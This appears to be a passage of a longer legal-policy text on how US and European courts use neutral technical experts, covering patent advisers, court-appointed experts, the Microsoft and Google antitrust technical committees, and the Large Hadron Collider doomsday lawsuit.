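Patent disputes about dry cleaning are easy to follow, but many patents cover harder subjects, such as microprocessors or drugs. According to Kumar's *Judging Patents*, most judges hear tutorials on the technology from the parties' experts, who then file competing reports on what the disputed terms mean. A judge with no scientific training chooses between them. In 2001 Kimberly Moore, who later became a patent appeals judge, put the reversal rate for trial judges' readings of patent claims at 33 percent. Judge Patti Saris of Massachusetts said that many of her colleagues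 hated patent cases and would offer to take five employee-benefits cases to get rid of one patent case.

Few patent cases get neutral help. Of about 5,500 that ended in 2005 and 2006, only 116 had a special master, and those cases had been running for about three years on average when the judge appointed one.

### TechSearch v. Intel: a tutor the parties could not question

*TechSearch, L.L.C. v. Intel Corp.* (Gajarsa, 2002) is the leading opinion on technical advisers in patent cases from the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all patent appeals. International Meta Systems had tried to build a processor that could emulate other companies' chips. After it went bankrupt, TechSearch bought its patent and sued Intel in 1998 over the P6 processors.

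The patent described a chip that worked in two modes. In its normal mode, it used instructions of a certain length. To emulate another chip, it added bits that redefined the original bits. Intel's P6 could run programs written for older Intel chips, and TechSearch argued that this was emulation. But the older instructions were part of the P6's own instruction set, and the chip handled old and new instructions in the same format.

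The trial judge settled the meaning of the claims on November 1, 1999. Eight days later he appointed Dr. Hearn as technical adviser for the rest of the case. Hearn agreed not to investigate on his own, give evidence or contact the parties. The judge promised to identify any unusual material Hearn relied on. Hearn was also supposed to swear at the start that he understood these terms and at the end that he had kept them. In January 2000 the judge ruled for Intel without a trial, on the ground that no reasonable jury could find infringement.

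TechSearch then noticed that Hearn had bought computer equipment and software, had billed for "research" and phone calls, and had never filed his closing affidavit. It suspected that he had run his own experiments on microprocessors and privately told the judge what he found. It wanted to question him under oath, as it could have questioned a Rule 706 expert.

The Federal Circuit refused because an adviser is not a witness. It also said the evidence did not convince it that Hearn had done any independent research. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the court held the lack of proof against a party that had no right to ask Hearn what he had done, which was the best way to find out.

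For future cases, Gajarsa set out safeguards, borrowing them from a dissent in an earlier Ninth Circuit case. A judge who appoints an adviser should:

- choose a neutral person through a fair and open procedure, and deal with any complaint about bias or qualifications;
- define and limit the adviser's duties, presumably in a document the parties can read;
- keep the adviser to the information in the case record, apart from general knowledge of the field;
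- make clear, perhaps in a written report, what the adviser taught the judge.

Such a report would have answered most of TechSearch's complaint. The Federal Circuit excused any shortcomings in Hearn's case because the judge had appointed him before the Ninth Circuit addressed the question.

### What an appeals court can check

Gajarsa suggested in a footnote that appeals judges take a "hard look" at any decision made with an adviser's help. He noted, quoting the same dissent, that a trial judge can recognize bad legal research from a law clerk but is "ill-equipped" to recognize bad technical advice.

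The appeals judges have a similar problem. When Kumar wrote, only five of the Federal Circuit's twelve judges had science-related degrees, and the court did not use those degrees to assign cases. Judge Timothy Dyk, who agreed with the result in *TechSearch*, admitted that "appellate review is not always perfect" and that a trial judge's view carries weight even when the appeals court is supposed to decide the question afresh. He thought Hearn might have influenced the trial judge too much, and the trial judge might have resolved questions that belonged to a jury.

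Dyk could still vote for Intel because he found a safer reason for each claim. One claim required two parts of the chip to connect directly, and TechSearch's expert had conceded that the P6 had an extra step between them. That kind of check works when the losing side admits a decisive fact, but it would be much less useful in a dispute about whether a new technology might cause a disaster, where the two sides may agree on very little.

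The footnote also raised the question of whether judges should use advisers at all when they decide the facts themselves, as they normally would when hearing a request to halt a dangerous experiment. This is a good reason to prefer an expert who testifies, like Arnold Brown, whose reasons the appeals court in the Reserve Mining case could read in the transcript.

Kumar thinks the Federal Circuit was too suspicious of technical advisers. The Ninth Circuit had called advisers a rarity, but she points out that it doesn't hear patent appeals, so its cases are weak evidence of how often a patent judge needs one. She adds that Federal Circuit judges hire law clerks with technical degrees and learn from them in private. No party can object to a clerk's qualifications or find out what the clerk said.

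The comparison with clerks is fair, but it supports being more open about clerks as much as it supports being less cautious about advisers. Some busy patent judges have set their own practices. Rodney Gilstrap of Texas, who handled more than four thousand patent suits between 2011 and 2017, regularly used a few trusted advisers to review the parties' tutorials and explain the technology to him.

### Monolithic Power v. O2 Micro: an expert for the jury

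A judge's technical adviser does not help the jury. In a dispute over circuits that control the power supply to laptop screens, Judge Claudia Wilken of Oakland called it "foolishness" to think that jurors would understand the technology. She expected them to reach a verdict anyway, and compared the process to a jousting contest.

O2 Micro accused Monolithic Power Systems of infringing its patent. Judge Wilken ordered the companies, over O2 Micro's objection, to confer on a Rule 706 expert, and they agreed on a Dr. Santi. He had 35 days to study the material and write his report. According to IPBiz's *Invalid to one, invalid to all* (2009), he spent more than 75 hours on the analysis, wrote 27 pages, gave depositions and met both sides' lawyers to prepare a tutorial for the court.

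Santi's testimony mostly supported Monolithic. Wilken told the jurors that he was an independent witness whom the parties had jointly retained at her direction, but that they should not give his opinion more weight for that reason. The jury found all the disputed claims invalid because the invention was obvious, meaning a skilled engineer could have arrived at it from existing technology.

O2 Micro appealed under the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in most federal civil cases for damages. It argued that jurors who hear that the court chose an expert will adopt his opinion, so the decision is no longer really theirs. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in 2009. Patent Decisions' *No Abuse of Discretion When an Appointed Neutral Expert Testifies* (2009) lists the court's reasons: the parties had agreed on Santi as the expert, they could call their own experts to attack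 him, Wilken had given a proper instruction, and the jurors had departed from Santi's testimony. The court regarded the rest of O2 Micro's argument as a policy complaint that Congress had rejected when it allowed Rule 706.

The parties' agreement is the weakest of these reasons, since O2 Micro agreed only on who the expert would be, and only after failing to prevent the appointment. The verdict is better evidence. Santi considered one of the six disputed claims obvious, while the jury considered all six obvious. Filewrapper's *Use of court-appointed expert not abuse of discretion* (2009) reported that the jury also found that Monolithic had infringed two claims, one more than Santi had found. The jurors clearly did not just copy his answers, since they went further than he did against O2 Micro on obviousness and against Monolithic on infringement. He may still have influenced them, because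 hearing a neutral expert call one claim obvious may make jurors readier to believe the same about the rest.

The extra findings had consequences outside the case, because once a court holds a patent claim invalid, the owner generally can't enforce it against anyone else. The Federal Circuit therefore also vacated a judgment in O2 Micro's separate lawsuit against Taiwan Sumida over the same patent.

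Judge Randall Rader, who wrote the opinion in *Monolithic*, said that telling a jury about an expert's neutral status "trouble[d] this court to some extent". He added that judges should use Rule 706 only in "rare and compelling circumstances". *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that the rule contains no such limit. Rader had cited one trial court opinion and one treatise for it. Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote that opinion, also wrote a book that Justice Breyer had cited when urging judges to appoint more experts.

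In another case between the same companies, Wilken still thought a neutral expert would help the jury, and she appointed Seth Sanders. The Northern District of California's *Order Concerning Duties and Instructions for Court-Appointed Expert Dr. Seth Sanders* required him to be independent of both sides and report on the technology.

### Do jurors defer to the court's expert?

Two experiments with mock jurors gave different answers. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed 686 registered voters a videotaped reenactment of a rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated as jurors and the other 146 served as alternates. The researchers made eight versions of the expert testimony by varying three things:

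- the subject, which was either rape trauma syndrome or a polygraph test;
- whether the expert testified for one side or in a neutral role;
- whether the testimony was one-sided or balanced.

Another group saw the trial without an expert. Jurors gave the neutral expert no more weight than a party's expert, and they did not think the trial less fair. But jurors who deliberated responded less to the content of neutral testimony. If the groups were roughly equal in size, about 240 deliberating jurors heard each kind of expert, enough to detect a large difference but perhaps not a small one.

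Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, presented mock jurors with a lawsuit over a car accident injury. All the jurors heard a medical expert for each side, and some also heard a third, appointed by the court, who agreed with either the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff was always an individual, while the defendant was sometimes a company. The jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert favored a company.

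The difference in design may explain much of the disagreement. In the rape trial, the researchers compared neutral testimony with partisan testimony. In the accident case, the court's expert broke a tie between two doctors, so some jurors may have just counted two against one. Cooper and Hall thought jurors were taking a mental shortcut by relying on who the expert was rather than working through the evidence.

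Neither trial involved anything as hard to follow as O2 Micro's circuits. Jurors who can't understand the testimony have more reason to use a shortcut, so these studies may understate the risk in patent cases. The exception for companies also matters because plaintiffs in many large scientific disputes are individuals suing a company. There, a neutral expert might more easily persuade a jury that a product is dangerous than that it is safe.

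Finnegan's *Experts in Patent Cases* notes that a judge can partly avoid the problem by not telling the jury who appointed the expert. But jurors then could not tell that this witness, unlike the others, was not hired by either side.

### Oracle v. Google: a neutral economist

A court can also need neutral help estimating damages. Oracle sued Google in 2010, claiming that the Android phone system infringed its patents and copyrights in the Java programming language. Google's expert estimated damages as low as zero, while Oracle's estimated $1.4 billion to $6.1 billion, according to Fulcrum (2011), a consulting firm. Judge William Alsup thought the calculation should start from $100 million, the price at which Java's previous owner had offered Google a license in 2006.

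In August 2011 Alsup appointed James Kearl, an economist at Brigham Young University, as a Rule 706 expert on damages. His *Order Appointing Rule 706 Expert and Counsel* (Alsup, 2011) also gave Kearl a lawyer who, unlike the implant panel's lawyers, worked for free. Kearl was to testify to the jury about damages if it found Google liable. Alsup made clear that he did not want a confidential adviser, according to the Northern District of California's *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2015).

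Before the first trial, both sides asked Alsup to exclude Kearl's report, and in April 2012 he granted each request in part. He applied the same gatekeeping test to his own expert as to anyone else's. According to Fish & Richardson's *Oracle v. Google*, he rejected some of Kearl's conclusions for failing to account for the value of the particular patents and copyrights in the lawsuit. A neutral economist can make this mistake as easily as a partisan one. Java included many things that Oracle was not suing over, so a fair price for the whole package would overstate the damages for the part in dispute.

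The jury found copyright infringement but could not agree on whether Google had made "fair use" of the code, a defense that excuses some copying. Before the second trial, Oracle asked Alsup to remove Kearl because he had testified for Samsung in a patent case against Apple that also involved Android. Alsup refused in November 2015. He had warned at the hearing that finding a replacement would delay the case by 18 months, according to CIO's *Oracle cries foul over expert in Java case against Google*.

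He may have been right that Kearl was impartial, but avoiding delay is a bad reason to keep an expert. The longer a neutral expert works on a case, the harder it is for a judge to take a new objection seriously. A court could reduce this problem by choosing a backup expert at the start, though it would have to pay that person to keep up with the case.

Oracle had suspected that Kearl would help Google, but by March 2016 Google was asking Alsup to disregard the court-appointed expert's assessment, calling it unreliable and likely to mislead the jury, according to Fortune's *Google Says It Doesn't Owe Oracle More Than $8 Billion in Damages* (2016). Both sides again asked Alsup to exclude parts of Kearl's testimony, according to his *Memorandum Opinion re Motions in Limine Concerning Rule 706 Expert* (Alsup, 2016). The second jury then found that Google's copying was fair use, and the Supreme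 Court agreed in 2021. No jury ever had to decide how much Google owed for the copying, so nearly five years of argument over Kearl's opinions affected no verdict.

Alsup could have waited for a finding of liability before appointing anyone, but the jury would then have had to wait months for a report. Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, defends the appointment of neutral economists, drawing on his experience as a damages expert for Judge Richard Posner. He argues that a neutral economist can help the judge decide which expert testimony to admit and help the jury decide whom to believe.

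### Judges with engineering degrees

Some European countries appoint scientists as judges. When Kumar described Germany's Federal Patent Court, more than half of its 102 judges had technical rather than legal qualifications. These technical judges were former patent examiners with a technical degree and at least five years of work in their field. They have the same lifetime appointments as the legally trained judges. Five judges hear a challenge to a patent's validity, and three of them are technical judges who can answer their legally trained colleagues' questions during deliberations. Ordinary regional courts handle infringement cases.

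Switzerland used neutral experts first. Each of its 26 cantons (regions) had a court that could hear patent cases, but the whole country produced only 15 to 20 a year, so many judges heard just one or two in a career. Swiss law did not let judges rely on the parties' experts for technical information, so they turned to court-appointed experts. Martin Lutz, a Swiss lawyer, complained of "almost blind reliance" on these experts, even when the experts' work was largely wrong. The Swiss experience is the best real-world evidence for the Federal Circuit's worry about advisers.

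In 2012 Switzerland moved patent cases to a national patent court with two permanent judges and a pool of part-time judges, including 27 with technical training. One technical judge sits on each three-member trial panel. If that judge draws on specialist expertise, the judge's technical opinion goes into the court record and the parties can respond to it, which TechSearch could not do with Hearn's advice.

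Many of the part-time judges also work as lawyers or patent attorneys, so conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when large companies sue each other in a small country. The court's president picks the panel and could in theory influence the result that way.

The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers much of the European Union, also uses technical judges, two of whom sit on each five-member appeal panel. Kumar believes that technical judges make decisions faster and probably more accurately, but she acknowledges there is little data to prove it. German patent judges' individual votes are secret. Switzerland introduced technical judges at the same time as a specialized court, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

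American trial judges nearly always sit alone, and Kumar thinks three-member panels would cost too much. She proposes that Congress pay a few busy patent courts to hire magistrate judges trained in both science and law to assist the main trial judges. The court in Delaware already had one with a doctorate in molecular biophysics. Kumar would start with one field, such as biology, and measure the results.

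Her plan depends on a steady supply of similar cases. A court that hears hundreds of patent suits can predict that it will need a biologist, but it could not predict which specialist it would need for the first lawsuit over a new kind of catastrophe.

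## Expert committees in antitrust: Microsoft and Google

A patent expert's work usually ends with the judgment, but a judge in an antitrust case may need expert help for years afterward. A company that has broken the law may have to change its software or share data with rivals, and someone has to check that it does. US courts have used committees of specialists for this purpose with Microsoft and Google. An earlier attempt to bring an outside expert into the Microsoft litigation failed because the judge had given the expert too much of his own job.

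### Lawrence Lessig, the "surrogate judge"

The Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1994 over its licensing terms and settled through a consent decree, a court order with terms the parties agreed on. Microsoft promised not to make computer manufacturers license a second product to get Windows, but it kept the right to develop "integrated products". In 1997 the department accused Microsoft of breaking the promise by making manufacturers take its web browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. Microsoft said the browser was part of Windows.

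Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found the decree too ambiguous to hold Microsoft in contempt, but he kept the case open to determine what the decree meant. In December 1997 he temporarily barred Microsoft from requiring the browser and appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who specialized in the internet, as special master. Lessig was to supervise discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), hear both sides, and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. Jackson appointed him because the case was urgent and technologically complex, according to Stanford University's *Order of Reference to Special Master*.

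Microsoft (1997) complained that the parties should have had a chance to check candidates for bias, and cited Lessig's writings to show why. The U.S. Department of Justice defended the choice of a lawyer who understood technology, arguing that a purely technical expert would be of no use in supervising fast, complex discovery. On February 2, 1998, the D.C. Circuit halted Lessig's work at Microsoft's request (Microsoft, 1998).

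The appeals court canceled the appointment that June in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (Williams and Wald, 1998). Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the court, rejected three arguments for keeping Lessig:

- The department compared him to a master who checks whether a party is obeying an order. Williams answered that "the issue here is interpretation, not compliance", since no one had yet settled what the decree required.
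- The department said the case was exceptionally complex. Williams replied that the disputed words were in plain English and the difficulty was working out what the parties had meant by them. He added that complexity is a reason to want an experienced judge.
- The department said Jackson could review Lessig's proposals afresh. Williams found no sign that Jackson had promised to, and Rule 53 then told judges to accept a master's factual findings unless they were clearly wrong. He thought a fresh review would not have saved the appointment anyway.

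The rule has since changed to provide for fresh review, but the limit Williams drew does not depend on the old wording. Without the parties' consent, a judge may give a master secondary work such as managing discovery or carrying out a remedy, but must personally decide the facts and law that determine whether a party is liable. A master who decides those questions becomes a "surrogate judge". The court did not decide whether Lessig was biased.

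Williams also read the decree in a way that made an expert unnecessary. Under this reading, Microsoft needed only a plausible claim that combining the browser with Windows brought some advantage that customers could not get by combining the two themselves. Judge Patricia Wald would have weighed the benefits of the combination against the evidence that browsers were a separate market. Williams objected that courts are "ill equipped to evaluate the benefits of high-tech product design".

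That is true of a judge working alone, but a neutral engineer could have explained how much the combination improved Windows and left the judge to decide whether that was enough. Williams had other reasons for rejecting Wald's test, including the decree's wording. Still, his argument shows that a lack of technical help can shape the law, in this case to Microsoft's benefit.

### The Microsoft committee, 2002–2011

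The government brought a broader monopoly case against Microsoft in 1998. Judge Jackson ordered the company broken up. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit overturned that order but upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The Justice Department then settled, and in November 2002 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered a judgment that created a technical committee.

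The committee had three members, all experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and provided an office on its campus. Members could interview employees, inspect documents and read the company's source code, but they had to keep what they learned confidential and could not speak publicly about their work.

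Their biggest task concerned communications protocols, the rules Windows computers follow to exchange information with servers. Microsoft had to license these protocols so that rivals' server software could work with Windows. Rivals' engineers could use them only if Microsoft's technical documentation was accurate, so the committee's staff tested it. They found so many errors and gaps that Microsoft began rewriting it in 2006. The judgment was supposed to expire in November 2007, but Kollar-Kotelly extended it because the documentation still was not ready. It ended in May 2011.

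Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee*, credit the committee's success largely to its deep access to Microsoft, and say the committee also turned the judgment's broad language into measurable benchmarks. Some of the contributors work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which have a commercial interest in strict supervision of Google, but their praise for the committee's monitoring is believable because it found faults that a judge could not have found by reading the parties' briefs. Five years into the judgment, however, rivals still did not have complete documentation, and a remedy this slow may come too late for the companies it is meant to help.

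### The Google committee

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying companies to distribute its search engine. Instead, he ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and ads under five-year licenses. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its US queries. The limit then falls, so the competitor has to build its own search engine.

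The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which Mehta signed on December 5, 2025, also created a technical committee. Its members must have expertise in listed fields, which include software, search technology, AI, economics and data privacy. AI is on the list partly because the judgment covers AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics. Mehta wanted to keep Google from using its dominance in search to take over the market for those products.

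| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3 | 5 |
| Who chooses them? | The plaintiffs and Microsoft choose one each; those two choose the third | The federal government, a group of states and Google choose one each; a majority of those three choose the rest |
| Expertise | Software design and programming | Software, search, AI, economics, behavioral science, privacy and security |
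| Ban on working for the company or its rivals | One year before serving and two years after | Six months before and one year after, unless the judge makes an exception |
| Access to source code | Yes, in confidence | Yes, and to algorithms, in confidence |
| Who pays? | Microsoft | Google |
| Reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six |
| Can the judge use its findings as evidence? | No | Yes, when a plaintiff tries to enforce the judgment |
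| Can anyone make members testify? | No | No |
| Duration | Five years, extended to eight and a half | Six years, unless the judge extends or ends it early |

Both companies had to pay for their own supervision, but Google has less influence over who supervises it. Microsoft and the plaintiffs each chose one committee member, and those two had to agree on a third. On the Google committee, the two members chosen by the plaintiffs can outvote Google's member when picking the last two. Google can object only that a candidate lacks the required expertise or has a conflict of interest. If Google disputes a bill, it must set the money aside and prove the expense unreasonable, and it usually has to pay the committee's legal costs even if it wins.

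The committee mostly advises. It investigates complaints from rivals and warns the plaintiffs about possible violations, and Google must let it interview staff and inspect documents and systems. The plaintiffs decide which competitors qualify and what privacy protections the shared data needs. Mehta consults the committee before deciding how often Google must share data about its users and how fast competitors must reduce their reliance on its results. Google may object to any recommendation and ask him to rule on it.

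This division of work fits the limit from the Lessig case, because Mehta decided liability himself and the committee deals only with the remedy. But the committee's members are less independent than a Rule 706 expert. Mehta wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that the committee "exists to serve Plaintiffs" in enforcing the judgment. The plaintiffs also approve its staff and expenses.

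The rule on evidence has another weakness. The plaintiffs could use a committee report to argue that Google had broken the judgment, but Google could not make the people who wrote it answer questions under oath. TechSearch faced a similar problem with the judge's adviser in its patent case against Intel, although Google will at least be able to read the committee's report.

### A slow first year

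On January 21, 2026, Mehta appointed Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). They did not start work in earnest until March 30, because they and the parties spent more than two months negotiating agreements on services, confidentiality and legal protection. Over the next five weeks, the three members set up a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and looked for two more members, according to the *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

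The committee also needed a plan for protecting Google's confidential information. On April 2 the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request for Google's recommendations and an interview with a knowledgeable employee. A month later Google had not supplied the recommendations or named the employee. Google sent its first draft of the source code access agreement on April 14, more than four months after the judgment, and the two sides were still negotiating it in early May. Google was quicker with other requests and produced documents on its search licensing deals within four days.

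The judgment called for all five members to be in place by early February, but the first three did not propose the other two until May 1. Mehta later approved their choices, Yale professor Dirk Bergemann and technology executive CJ Saretto, as Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reported. The plaintiffs expected competitors to start receiving data and search results in late fall 2026 at the earliest. Mehta had allowed for about a year of preparation when he set the six-year term, so this timeline was slow but not unexpected.

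The committee's first major dispute was over Google's access to its rivals' confidential information. Competitors have to submit business plans to qualify for Google's data, and a DuckDuckGo executive warned that Google could use those plans to undermine its challengers, according to Courthouse News' *DOJ takes aim at Google's access to rival data*. Google argued that due process required letting its lawyers see everything from outside companies that the committee had considered in forming a recommendation.

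Mehta mostly sided with the plaintiffs in his May 29 *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Google gets each recommendation, the reasons for it and the outside material the committee relied on for its main points, and can ask for more. To get the underlying material for a decision on whether a competitor qualifies, Google must believe in good faith that it needs it. Mehta worried that companies would tell the committee less if Google automatically saw what they submitted.

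His compromise is reasonable for a committee that depends on information from Google's rivals. But a document that the committee considered and set aside may show that its recommendation is wrong, and Google will have trouble requesting a document it does not know about.

### Can supervision work?

The main argument for a committee is that the company knows far more about its systems than the court does. For instance, the judgment requires Google to give competitors search results about as quickly and reliably as it gives them to other customers. If a competitor complains of delays and Google blames the competitor's own software, Mehta cannot tell who is right. An engineer with access to both systems could test them. Arnao and colleagues recommend testing Google's compliance measures before Google adopts them, because a company can obey the wording of an order with a design that works badly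 for its rivals.

Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* contrasts this approach with the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which leaves Google considerable freedom to decide how to comply with similar requirements. The article argues that Google has used that freedom to weaken the requirements. In the US case, the plaintiffs and the committee take the lead in deciding how Google must comply.

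A committee can also make violations easier to punish. To prove contempt, the government needs clear and convincing evidence that the company violated a clear and unambiguous provision. Its 1997 contempt request against Microsoft failed because the decree was ambiguous. If a committee works out how many milliseconds of delay are acceptable and the judge writes that number into an order, a later violation is much easier to prove.

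But the committee can only report a violation to the plaintiffs, who then have to persuade Mehta to act. It cannot fine Google or give it orders. The committee also depends on Google for money, documents and access to code, and a company can slow the work without openly refusing. Mehta can punish Google for not paying promptly, but it is harder to prove that a month's delay in naming an employee was deliberate.

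Slow supervision is more tolerable in a dispute over competition than in one over safety. Google kept running its search business while the committee hired staff. A judge who thought a technology might cause a catastrophe would probably have to stop the dangerous activity until the inspectors were ready.

Some critics think judges use supervision to avoid stronger remedies. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising technology business in a separate case. Google must instead relax its rules and appoint an antitrust monitor (Hale 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*). Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that both judges had found violations but left Google with the "competitive weapons" it had used. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the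 government in both cases. A sale would need less long-term supervision but could do more damage if the judge had misread the market.

In July 2026 the plaintiffs in the search case also asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states say Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported.

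Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling itself, which would leave the committee with nothing to supervise. Google argues in its brief that it won its position by competing on the merits, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the appeals were still undecided in early December 2026.

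## The Large Hadron Collider lawsuit: a claim that the Earth was at risk

In March 2008 two residents of Hawaii sued, claiming that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator about to start up near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Judge Mehta's committee can take years over Google's search data because a late remedy still does some good, but no remedy would be possible after the harm alleged here. Two federal courts ruled against the plaintiffs without judging the physics or appointing an expert. Eric Johnson, a law professor who wrote about the case as a puzzle the courts had yet to solve, gives the fullest account of how a judge might have handled the science.

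### What the plaintiffs feared

The LHC belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The collider sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometer ring and smashes them together. Some of the energy turns into new particles, including the Higgs boson, which physicists discovered there in 2012. CERN designed the machine for proton collisions seven times as energetic as those in the next most powerful collider.

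Walter Wagner was a retired radiation safety officer and Luis Sancho a Spanish science writer, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. Their complaint described three ways the collisions might end the world:

- A microscopic black hole could survive, sink into the Earth and slowly consume it.
- A strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange matter", could convert the ordinary matter it touched into more of itself, until the planet was a dense ball about 100 meters across.
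- A magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, could make the protons in ordinary atoms decay.

The possibility of a black hole got the most attention, partly because physicists had changed their minds about it. As Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), reviewers of an earlier collider on Long Island wrote in 1999 that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make one, assuming that space has three dimensions. In 2001 two teams of theorists calculated that the LHC might be powerful enough if space has hidden extra dimensions, and one of the theorists suggested it could produce a black hole every second.

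Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly by emitting radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974, but nobody has observed this radiation. A black hole that did not evaporate would still grow slowly, because it would be so much smaller than an atom that it could pass through solid rock and rarely hit anything.

### Two dismissals

Wagner and Sancho, acting without a lawyer, sued CERN and the US agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the government to study environmental effects before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. If they had won, the government would only have had to write the study.

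Chief Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on September 26, 2008. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008) gives two reasons why the American role was not a major federal action. The government had contributed $531 million, less than 10 percent of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and courts had found similar shares too small in earlier cases. It also had no control over the project, because it was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Gillmor therefore had no jurisdiction, and she did not consider the government's other arguments, including its argument about standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed the statute so that the debate could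 be held in federal court.

Three physicists had filed a brief with Gillmor. One was Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate who had helped start the strangelet scare in 1999 when he answered a letter from Wagner in a magazine. He dismissed black holes but mentioned strangelets as a respectable, if speculative, possibility. When Wagner appealed, the physicists thought he was presenting their brief as support for his side. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed another brief on their behalf, urging the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

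The court did so on August 24, 2010, but for a different reason. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) held that Wagner lacked standing on every count:

- **Injury.** He needed a credible threat of harm, and had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". A speculative fear was not enough.
- **Cause.** CERN had proposed and built the collider. The destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to a missing American environmental study.
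- **Remedy.** Nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so it was not a party, and a ruling against the US government would not stop the machine.

The opinion is unpublished, so it is generally not a precedent. The points about cause and remedy would also matter much less if the US government ran the collider itself. The point about injury is a bigger obstacle to lawsuits over existential risk. Someone who fears an unprecedented disaster needs scientific evidence to show that the threat is credible, and a court may dismiss the case before hearing any. Reserve Mining's opponents could at least point to asbestos workers who had died. A plaintiff with a sworn statement from a qualified physicist might have done better than Wagner, since the judges commented on how little he had alleged and did not analyze the theory.

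The government and the Atlantic Legal Foundation had both argued that Wagner had no injury particular to himself. The Ninth Circuit did not adopt this argument, so *Sancho* does not establish that nobody can sue over a danger to everyone.

Opponents also failed in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed a lawsuit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons. Johnson thought a plaintiff might be able to sue CERN itself in Illinois, where a laboratory handles some of the LHC's data.

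### CERN's two safety reviews

Six scientists, one of them from CERN, wrote the laboratory's 2003 review and concluded that any black holes would evaporate and so posed no conceivable risk. A year later William Unruh, a physicist who had helped establish the theory that black holes evaporate, co-wrote a paper calling this an open question. He did not think the LHC was dangerous, and told the New York Times that for black holes not to evaporate, physics "would really, really have to be weird."

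Five CERN physicists wrote the 2008 review: John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. They relied on a long paper by Mangano and Steven Giddings, one of the theorists who had predicted black holes at the LHC in 2001. This time the main argument came from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space:

1. Cosmic rays have always struck the Earth, some of them with more energy than the LHC can produce. The review estimated that nature had already run the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programs on this planet, which is still here.
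2. That does not quite settle the matter for black holes. One made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might fly straight through the Earth. The LHC's protons meet head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay.
3. White dwarfs, the dense remains of burned-out stars, could stop even the fast ones. Giddings and Mangano identified eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.
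4. If cosmic rays could make stable, dangerous black holes, those eight stars should have been destroyed long ago.

The evidence from stars mattered because the slow growth of black holes did not fully answer the concern. Giddings and Mangano calculated that in a universe with seven dimensions, including time, a black hole would need at least six billion years to threaten the Earth, and the Sun may swallow the planet by then. With five dimensions, it might need only 300,000 years.

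Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, challenged the paper within weeks. He argued that under another model, black holes might grow quickly inside the Earth even though they had not destroyed the white dwarfs. He also said that black holes smaller than the paper assumed might pass through those stars. Giddings and Mangano disputed the first argument, and Johnson found no reply to the second. Two physicists who had developed the model behind Plaga's first argument later co-wrote a paper arguing that the LHC could not cause such a catastrophe, which considerably weakens that argument.

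### Did the reviewers have too much at stake?

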